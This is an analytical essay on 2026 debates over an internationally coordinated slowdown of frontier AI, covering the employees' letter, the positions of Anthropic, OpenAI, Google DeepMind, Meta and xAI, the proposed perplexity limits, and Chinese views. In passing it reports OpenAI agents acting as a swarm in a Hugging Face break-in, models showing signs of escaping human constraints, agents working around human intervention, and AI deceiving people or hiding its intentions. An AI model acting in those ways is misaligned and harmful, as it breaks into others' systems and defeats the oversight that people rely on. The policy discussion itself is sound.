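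A few signatories described what they wanted governments to build. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, argued that a system for pacing AI development must be international, because no country can set the pace alone while others are racing. She also wanted it to be measurable, with rigorous evaluations that outsiders can verify, and opposed arbitrary thresholds because they could miss the real risk while holding back innovation. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start domestically, by making companies disclose more about how they train frontier models and use them internally, but he thought that "transparency alone won't solve an international race". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, went further than most, writing that governments might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, and should build the trust and infrastructure for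 it in advance.

Most of the remaining 50 comments are about the speed of AI progress. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, said that models were doing more of his team's work every month. His colleague Alex Cloud said that within a year he had stopped writing code and now gave high-level instructions to Claude, Anthropic's model. About a dozen comments mention coordination or collective action without making clear whether countries or only companies should take part. Several signatories had reservations about pacing AI development at all. Danny Sawyer of Google thought it would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he believed a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

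Few commenters gave relations with China as their reason for signing. Most had signed because of what they were seeing at work. The 50 are not evidence that most commenters were indifferent to international cooperation, because the commenters had just signed a request for an international effort and had no need to repeat it. They were also only 6% of first-day signatories, and people with unusually strong feelings are more likely to comment.

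### Would China wait?

The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web, asked why China should hold back just because American laboratories did. This is a good objection to American companies slowing down alone, and most signatories would agree with it. The letter presents competitive pressure as the reason for an international effort. Moore made the same point as a condition of his support, and Sutskever wrote that the plan "works only if it is done internationally".

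Catalini's question is harder to answer when it concerns the effort the signatories proposed. China might refuse to join, or join and cheat. Only Thiessen's comment offers a reason to think China is willing, based on what China has indicated. Song and Wolfe would reply that verification can replace trust, but the signatories admit that the world lacks the tools for it. Their case for starting early still holds. If nobody can yet tell whether China would accept a verifiable slowdown, or whether verification would work, research could help settle both questions, and it would require giving up much less than a slowdown would. The research would still be useful if China refused at first but became willing after an accident.

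American willingness was also in doubt, because the Trump administration had argued that international governance of AI would handicap the United States against China. One reader of thezvi's post predicted that the letter would fail for this reason and compared it to the physicists' letters against nuclear weapons. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, disagreed, arguing that officials know they lack expertise and that a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify acting. The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September fall well short of the tools the signatories wanted, and neither government has linked the agreement to the letter.

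### Could the companies simply stop?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the request disingenuous. "It is their company. They could just stop", he wrote. The criticism applies most to Amodei and the other leaders who signed, because they help set the pace they complain about. It applies less to junior engineers, who can resign but cannot stop a training run.

The signatories argue that a company that stops alone gives up its position without making anyone safer. Axios describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be better off if all slow down, but whoever slows down alone loses ground to the rest. An OpenAI employee who posts as Viemccoy valued the letter because it called on the government to do something that laboratories could not do by themselves. Competition law is another obstacle. Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Chan of Google both mentioned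 antitrust rules, under which rivals that agree to hold back their products can face prosecution. A government can permit such an agreement or impose the same limits on everyone.

This answer is sound for a general slowdown, but it does not excuse the companies from acting alone where they can. Semafor reports that OpenAI stopped training the model involved after the Hugging Face incident, so a company can evidently halt a particular project when it is alarmed enough. Thezvi argued that each laboratory would benefit from moving resources into alignment whether or not the others did, and Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government stepped in. Sinofsky would have less to criticize if the companies had offered in the letter to do these things.

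### Who would gain from a slower pace?

Critics also suspected the largest companies of trying to keep smaller rivals out, a common complaint about safety letters from the industry. The Next Web calls this "a charge, not a proven motive". A slowdown limited to the frontier would restrict Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta before it affected any start-up. But it could still help those companies keep their lead, because rivals would not be allowed to move faster to catch up.

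Several signatories shared the worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" and said he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many pause proposals would put control of AI in a few hands, and he wanted work on a better mechanism to begin early so that it would be ready. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems into private use, beyond independent scrutiny.

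None of them applied the point to China, but it applies there too. Beijing already accuses Washington of wanting to monopolize the AI industry. If the United States proposed holding everyone to a common pace while American companies led and American export controls stayed in place, Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether the purpose was safety or keeping China in second place permanently. The signatories didn't need to answer that question because they asked for tools and not for any particular pace, but governments using the tools would need to answer it.

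### Does the letter understate the danger?

In a clause-by-clause commentary that thezvi reproduces, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, criticised the letter for saying too little. The letter opens by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed". He thought this was a strange way to describe a disagreement among experts over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once.

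Soares thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, while signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity. He also saw little point in security measures and oversight once AI systems were improving themselves in earnest. He would have replaced that clause with one saying that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He was still glad the letter existed, and praised its frankness about automated research and its clear request for help.

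Thezvi agreed that Soares' sentence was better but defended the weaker one, because the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. He was probably right about the signatures, since many commenters qualified even their support for preparing. As a result of the compromise, Washington received a request from people who want very different things. Some want a negotiated slowdown as soon as possible, and others want an emergency brake that they hope never to use.

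## Where do the leading AI companies and their chief executives stand?

By the end of 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose employees had supplied most of the July signatures, had gone beyond asking for tools and backed slowing frontier development in coordination with other countries. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had argued for a slower pace and international minimum standards. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to spread powerful AI widely. Neither he nor Elon Musk of xAI had a clear public position on working with China. None of these leaders had proposed that the United States give up its lead.

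### Anthropic

Anthropic supported export controls well before it supported slowing down. In March 2025 it asked for tighter limits on chip sales, which put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia, as Semafor reported. That June, Jack Clark, a co-founder, told a House committee that without strong controls the infrastructure for training frontier models could move overseas, as the production of solar panels and batteries had (Clark, 2025). In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task was to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

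Dario Amodei explained the thinking behind the controls in a conversation with Hassabis at Davos on 20 January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Amodei thought AI might outperform people at everything within a year or two, while Hassabis expected it to take five to ten years. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, pointed out that he could just slow down, he replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. But he said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. He compared selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would profit from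 making the casings.

In January, Amodei saw export controls as a substitute for an agreement with China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same period, he described himself as "generally a skeptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI". He made an exception for biological weapons, arguing that even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. He also ranked the groups that might use AI to seize or entrench power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI came second and AI companies fourth. He nevertheless wanted to arm democracies with AI, within limits, because he saw no other way to defeat autocracies.

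By September, Amodei (2026) had decided that AI development must slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had acted as a swarm in the Hugging Face break-in, and he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

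His plan had three steps, which he said did not have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping to address legal obstacles. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek whatever coordination was possible with authoritarian governments, while acknowledging how hard it is to verify compliance.

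Amodei also argued that until China joined them, democracies should slow down only by an amount "limited by the lead" their companies held over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided a disaster, they could leave China able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

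In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed what Trump and Xi had agreed at the September summit, applauding the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China and encouraging further cooperation. He restated his third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

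On the ladder of engagement, Anthropic therefore supports the incident channel and would accept a conditional agreement to slow down if each side could verify it, but it rejects a binding halt. It hopes for the conditional agreement more than it expects one. In an interview with CBS News after the September essay, Amodei said he had "a hawkish position on China". According to Shultz, he conceded only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty banning the use of AI to make biological weapons, the same exception he had made in January. Events since then had made him more worried about the pace of AI but apparently no more trusting of Beijing.

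### Do export controls and a slowdown fit together?

Amodei has long denied any conflict between fearing a race and trying to stay ahead in it. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward, but that a country with a comfortable lead would have some time to spare.

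If American companies were six months ahead, under Amodei's rule they could spend up to six months on safety work before Chinese projects caught up. If tighter chip controls stretched the lead to a year, they could spend up to a year. Hawks who want to stay ahead and safety advocates who want time to slow down could therefore support the same controls.

But American companies can slow down only until China catches up. The two countries would then be evenly matched, which is the situation Amodei most wants to avoid. The companies would have to speed up again unless the controls had rebuilt their lead or China had agreed to slow down too. He therefore needs the third step, although he doubts that much of it is achievable.

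The lead may also be too short to provide much time. Stanford's index showed it was already narrow in March, and in July a Chinese model, Kimi K3, reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios. Chip controls seem to hinder Chinese companies. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that his problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, never money. An executive in Tencent's cloud business said something similar in May 2025. Kimi K3 came after both statements, which suggests that a real handicap did not keep Chinese developers far behind.

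It is unclear how to measure the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI. America might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories and vehicles, and a better benchmark score does not give a country the capacity to build drones. Amodei's ceiling depends on the answer, because a government that doesn't know which capabilities count, or how many months separate the two countries in each, cannot work out how much delay the lead allows.

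Some safety advocates think Amodei's ceiling on a US slowdown is too low, because slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic pacing would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to draw on. *America First* considers whether the United States could pace AI on its own, on the view that no other country can produce a frontier model. Amodei wants to crack down on Chinese companies that distill American models. If distillation matters as much as he believes, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and the United States could slow down by more than its present lead without losing it. Kimi K3 is a reason not to rely on this too heavily, unless most of its ability came from American models.

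A bigger difficulty is giving China a reason to agree. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Chip controls can serve as a bargaining tool if Washington is willing to ease them in return for something, but Amodei has not said what China could do to have them relaxed. If they stay in place whatever China does, they cannot reward it for slowing down.

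Amodei's two positions are consistent as advice to Washington. The controls protect the American lead, the lead allows time for caution, and talks with China might one day make the lead less important. But they are incomplete as an offer to Beijing, because China would have to accept both the restrictions and the slowdown. Amodei could answer that a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe is reason enough to join. China would have to be very worried about loss of control to agree, and its leaders have so far committed to much less.

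### OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its emphasis more than Anthropic has. In 2023 it argued for global coordination on governing superintelligence. By May 2025 Sam Altman was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute, which tracks the companies' statements on extreme risks. Also in 2025, OpenAI's submission on the US AI Action Plan stressed staying ahead of China. OpenAI's 2026 plan, *Built to benefit everyone*, favours an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown.

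The shift had begun by November 2025, when OpenAI wrote that research on alignment could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as it approached recursive self-improvement. OpenAI still wanted American leadership. Altman's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summary of his *Financial Times* article, he wanted a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. The forum would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage to make members comply. That leverage would be weakest against China, which has a large market and strong models of its own, and Chinese leaders would have to accept certification by a body led by their main rival.

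Altman, Amodei and Hassabis addressed the leaders of the G7 at Évian in June 2026. According to the technology news site TechRound, they agreed that AI would soon be extremely powerful and that it posed risks to national security, but they disagreed on who should govern it. Amodei wanted the United States and its democratic allies to form a coalition to set standards and isolate adversaries such as China. Altman argued for broad access and warned against concentrating power in too few hands. He told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine". Hassabis wanted an international technical body, supported by the leading laboratories, that would update its standards every quarter.

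Of the three, only Amodei's proposal excluded China by design. Three months later, in September, he called for global coordination. The two proposals overlap, because the second step of his September plan is also a coalition of democracies. But a country that isolates China in the meantime may find it harder to reach the third step.

In July Altman talked to the White House about building tools to pace AI development, so that the government could use them if it ever needed to. According to Axios, he wanted the government, not any one company, to control the tools and make the decisions. This is preparation for a slowdown, and it does not settle whether China would take part.

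OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was blunter in early September. He wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, and that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also reports the response of the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, two days later: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Altman, who was reportedly due to attend the state dinner for Xi later that month, had also welcomed Amodei's plan. By the time of the summit, then, Altman and Amodei had both publicly supported a slower pace, but Bessent, who led the economic talks with China, had not.

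### A shared limit on development

On 22 November, three days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Pachocki made the more specific proposal that frontier developers adopt "common limits" on their models and commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

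Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely fragments the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss. On OpenAI's private code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or a perplexity of about 2.

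Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. Kaplan said he was eager to work on shared measures and wrote that the aim must be to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. Kaplan argued that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would expand reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path".

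Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the results are not comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split words into more fragments, which lowers their perplexity per fragment and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to dislike the proposal, but outside researchers have found faults in it too. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a simple version would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing development, partly because companies could game it. They give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably score worse than its abilities warrant.

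If OpenAI and Anthropic cannot yet compare their models on this measure, an American and a Chinese company could not either, since they would have even less reason to trust each other's private figures. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Pachocki's essay and one that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November include no outside checks. Without such checks, the industry standard Pachocki described would depend on the companies' word. The main difficulty Amodei raised at Davos, enforcing an agreement with China, remains unaddressed.

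Anthropic relies more on people inside the companies. Besides the embedded evaluators, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of Anthropic's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A foreign government that believed these figures could learn something from them about the pace of development.

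China might not learn much from an outside evaluation of an American AI company. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one. The evaluators still saw the evidence, so a similar arrangement could work between rivals if both trusted the evaluators. China would have to accept their conclusions without seeing much of the evidence.

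### Google DeepMind

Hassabis has supported international cooperation more consistently than Amodei and with less emphasis on beating China. At Davos he said that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, was an obstacle to getting AI right. He thought an international understanding on "minimum safety standards for deployment" was vitally needed because the technology would cross borders and affect all of humanity. He added that it might be good to go slightly slower than even his own forecast, though "that would require some coordination that is hard".

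In the transcript of the session, only Amodei argues for restrictions on chip sales. Hassabis neither endorses nor opposes them, although Digital Watch wrote in its summary that both men supported them. The conversation therefore doesn't show that Hassabis supports Amodei's strategy.

On 14 July Hassabis published a more detailed plan that covered only the United States. He proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Its reviews of models before release would be voluntary at first, but it could later require them for market access. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block dangerous models from the start, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan. Axios found that all three leading chief executives wanted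 the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

Hassabis's position is hard to place on the ladder, because minimum deployment standards would govern which models companies release, not how fast they develop them. Safety tests and quarterly standards would require China and the United States to exchange research, which is the second rung. His support for a slower pace is closer to the fifth, but he has described it as desirable without proposing how the two countries would agree to it. The Future of Life Institute contrasts his frequent warnings with the silence of Google's own leaders on extreme risks. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the biggest risk could be missing out.

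### Meta and xAI

Zuckerberg's main fear is that a few companies or governments will control superintelligence. On 28 July, the day the employees' letter appeared, he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against this. In 2024 he had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he worried more about an untrustworthy actor having very strong AI, "whether it's an adversarial government or an untrustworthy company". He called deception by AI systems a longer-term, theoretical risk.

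This is in effect a view about competition with China, not cooperation. If the danger is that an adversary will have powerful AI and others will not, giving it to everyone is a defence, and a slowdown would only delay that defence. Wide access could make an agreement with China harder to reach. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone in China or elsewhere can copy and modify the model. Neither government could then recall it or guarantee how people used it. An agreement to limit the largest training runs could still work, because it would restrict models before anyone published them.

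Musk has warned about AI for longer than any of the others. He called it humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and in 2024 he put the chance of it going bad at 10–20%. But the Future of Life Institute found that xAI did not publicly share information about extreme risks. Musk also welcomed Amodei's three-part September plan, which has coordination with China as its last step. Welcoming the whole plan is not much evidence of his view on one step, so neither Musk nor xAI can be placed on the ladder with confidence.

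### How much does commercial interest explain?

Critics offer the simpler explanation that each company recommends what suits its business. The companies' positions on chips and open models fit this explanation well. Anthropic sells access to closed models and wants to restrict the chips and distillation that help Chinese competitors. Nvidia sells chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied companies in July behind a letter in favour of open models. The letter also defends distillation as a legitimate technique, and Willison observed that Anthropic did not sign it. Shultz argues that the distillation Amodei complains about is a commercial concern, not a threat to national security.

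Some critics also suspect the motives behind Amodei's call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei made it, Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It was also boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position might well want a slowdown that preserved its lead. Other critics have accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder.

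Amodei replies that Anthropic has often put its principles ahead of its commercial interests. In his November essay he wrote that it had repeatedly "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". In January he was more specific, writing that for some models, the filters that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the total cost of running them. Similarly, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", a phrase quoted by The Rupture Brief.

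These costs are some evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, though most of the figures come from the companies themselves. They are weaker evidence about the companies' positions on China, because a company can spend heavily on safety at home while recommending whatever China policy suits it. Anthropic's motives are also hard to separate, because Amodei believes that a company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices most effectively when it is ahead. If he is right, Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to stay ahead, and its efforts to do so cannot show which matters more to him. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field.

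At Évian, Amodei wanted to isolate China, while Hassabis proposed an international technical body and Altman stressed broad access. Commercial interest explains this disagreement poorly, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete with the same Chinese developers and would all benefit from weaker Chinese competition. Amodei's fear of a dictatorship with powerful AI, which he set out at length in January, accounts for the difference better than Anthropic's commercial interest does. Whether his reasoning about enforcement and the size of the American lead is right also does not depend on who offers it.

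Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, so his main objection would stand even if Amodei were entirely sincere. Amodei and Altman say they want governments to decide. Amodei has outlined legislation with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on automated research, and Anthropic has promised substantial money to support its earlier testing proposal. OpenAI's record is less convincing. In a post quoted by Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores accused it of trying to weaken or defeat bills in several states, including Massachusetts, that would require third-party audits. To coordinate a slowdown, an international organisation would need inspections at least as intrusive as those audits.

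## What do Chinese researchers say, and what have they signed with colleagues abroad?

Inspectors for such an organisation would have to work in Chinese laboratories too, and many Americans assume that China would never agree to slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. People in the AI industry kept telling him that they were not experts on China, then defending American strategy on the basis of what China would do.

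Some of China's best-known AI scientists have warned that superintelligence could end humanity, and a few have signed a call to prohibit it. Chinese specialists in US-China relations have mostly limited their requests to talks, better communication about incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. The leaders of Chinese AI companies have talked more about building self-improving systems than about restraining them.

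### Scientists and policy experts

Zeng Yi, who studies AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and runs an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, has given some of the starkest warnings. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In March 2024 he told an interviewer that a system far more intelligent than people would see humans "as humans see ants". Both quotations appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zeng also signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk.

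In June 2025, Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, called for attention to "existential risks". "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", he warned. Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, help lead CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

MIRI says all three are concerned about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but it quotes nothing from Xue on the subject. His recent writing is about institutions. In *The Current State of Global AI Governance and Its Opportunities*, Xue (2026) wrote in October that global governance of AI had moved that year from forming a consensus to building institutions. Xi had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai three months earlier.

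MIRI compiled the quotations to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, which it has reason to want to believe because it hopes for an international halt. Seven of the 11 entries are statements by officials, government documents or reports of Xi's views. The quotations from Zeng and Yao show that both men take the danger of superintelligence seriously, but they do not mention the United States or show whether either man expects it to cooperate.

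Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has been much more specific about the United States. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by researchers on the centre's AI project. In hers, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xiao proposed that the two countries hold more expert dialogues on frontier risks, communicate better about major incidents, discuss evaluation and safety testing, and build confidence over military AI and cyber operations. Her main reason was the risk of misunderstanding. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to interpret, a government may struggle to tell a malfunction from an attack, and in a crisis it could respond to an accident as if it were an attack.

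These proposals are in the lower half of the ladder of engagement. In September Trump and Xi agreed to two of them, a dialogue and an incident channel. Xiao put most of the responsibility for change on Washington, which she thinks treats AI too much as a contest. She did not ask either country to slow down.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao listed loss of control over advanced systems first among the technical risks that the United States and China share. He wanted the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. He expected deeper cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons to be hard, because the two sides distrust each other and would struggle with openness and verification. He still proposed detailed risk assessments of nuclear weapon systems and red lines that both countries could accept, though he called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic.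 In less sensitive areas, including climate monitoring and public health, he wanted them to cooperate as much as possible. Dean Ball of OpenAI had thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Sun agreed that no framework could work without both, but he denied that the aim was a "G2", in which two powers settle matters for everyone, and wanted them to take their proposals to the United Nations.

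Concern about loss of control extends beyond the scholars who regularly meet foreigners. Guangming Online's *How Do You Draw Boundaries for AI Agents?* (2026) reports a talk by Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system. Speaking at a domestic conference on large models on 20 November 2026, Fang saw no evidence that AI was conscious, but argued that it could be dangerous without being so. He said that an agent that gives its goal more weight than its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get around it. He blamed reinforcement learning in particular, because it rewards a system for the result and can weaken the safety constraints on how the system gets there. Two weeks later, Kaplan of Anthropic expressed a related worry when he warned against pushing companies towards more reinforcement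 learning.

Fang proposed four rules:

- AI may plan for itself, but may not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- It may improve itself, but may not approve its own evolution.
- It may use resources, but may not set up a self-sustaining cycle of expansion.
- It may call on tools, but may not widen its own permissions.

The second rule would allow automated AI research as long as people authorised each step. This is close to Kaplan's aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Fang offered the rules as principles for making AI safe, not as terms for an agreement with the United States, but the second could be a reasonable place for negotiators to start looking for common ground.

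### What do leaders of Chinese AI companies say about self-improving AI?

Western experts long believed that Chinese companies were not "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that human-level AI is coming and acting on that conviction. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, gave a similar impression in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He described the Chinese AI community as caring less than its American counterpart about AGI timelines or an intelligence explosion, and more about useful applications.

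Company leaders sounded different in 2026. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event in Beijing, that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Luo already saw "an implementable and actionable path" to it. According to jacquesthibs, Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea" by November, when Zhipu was planning its self-training model.

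Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad), considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI that could transform research but also creates new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). He shares some of the concerns of the American employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* but, unlike them, has not called for tools to slow the process down.

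Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but do not yet expect, or plan for, artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far surpass people. This would help explain why their leaders can discuss AI self-improvement calmly. Someone who expects AI to become as good as a skilled engineer will worry about unemployment, security and misuse, all of which an ordinary regulator can address. Only someone who expects AI to go well beyond that level has a strong reason to want a slowdown or a treaty.

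This position seems hard to sustain. If a model can do an engineer's share of the work of building its successor, it is hard to see why later models would stop at the engineer's level. Either the companies doubt that self-improvement will go as far as American laboratories fear, or they have not thought the idea through, or their leaders are not saying publicly all that they think. Luo was speaking to policymakers and investors, and companies have good reason to talk about progress to such an audience. Jacquesthibs offers the distinction as an impression and expects that opinion could shift quickly, as it has been shifting in the West.

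Another Chinese answer to fears of losing control of AI is more confident. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report, begins by imagining that Beijing might respond to a rogue system by cutting its power, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. A state that could do all of this would be better placed than most to contain an early accident, but these measures would do little against a system that had already copied itself to computers abroad, or one clever enough to hide its intentions until nobody could switch it off.

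### How much does the *Qiushi* article signal?

When Amodei called for global pacing of AI development in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed a slowdown as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies because it sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

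Two months later the Party journal *Qiushi* published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, signed Qing Yuan (2026). Qing lists the risks of deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and miscalculation by military AI, and finds it "more alarming still" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an intelligence explosion, Qing writes, AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Qing concludes that no single country can manage such risks alone.

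According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also take the key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, which English speakers translate as "intelligence explosion", to mean a burst of intelligence, which need not involve runaway self-improvement. In either translation, the sentence still describes a threat to human survival.

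The November article appears to go further than earlier writing from the same publisher. *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong's commentary *Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026) three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Zhong considered loss of control a real risk, but on existential threats only cited the views of others, including Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and, as a sceptic, Yann LeCun. Qing made the claim directly, in the print journal. The website repeated Qing's passage word for word in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026) on 27 November, eight days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. So the editors did not regard the passage as a mistake, but its reuse by the same publisher is no evidence that anyone else in the Party agrees.

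Xi's own words are more cautious. Zhong and Qing both draw on a speech he gave in July and repeat the same formula about building systems of law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. Neither attributes the warning about human survival to Xi.

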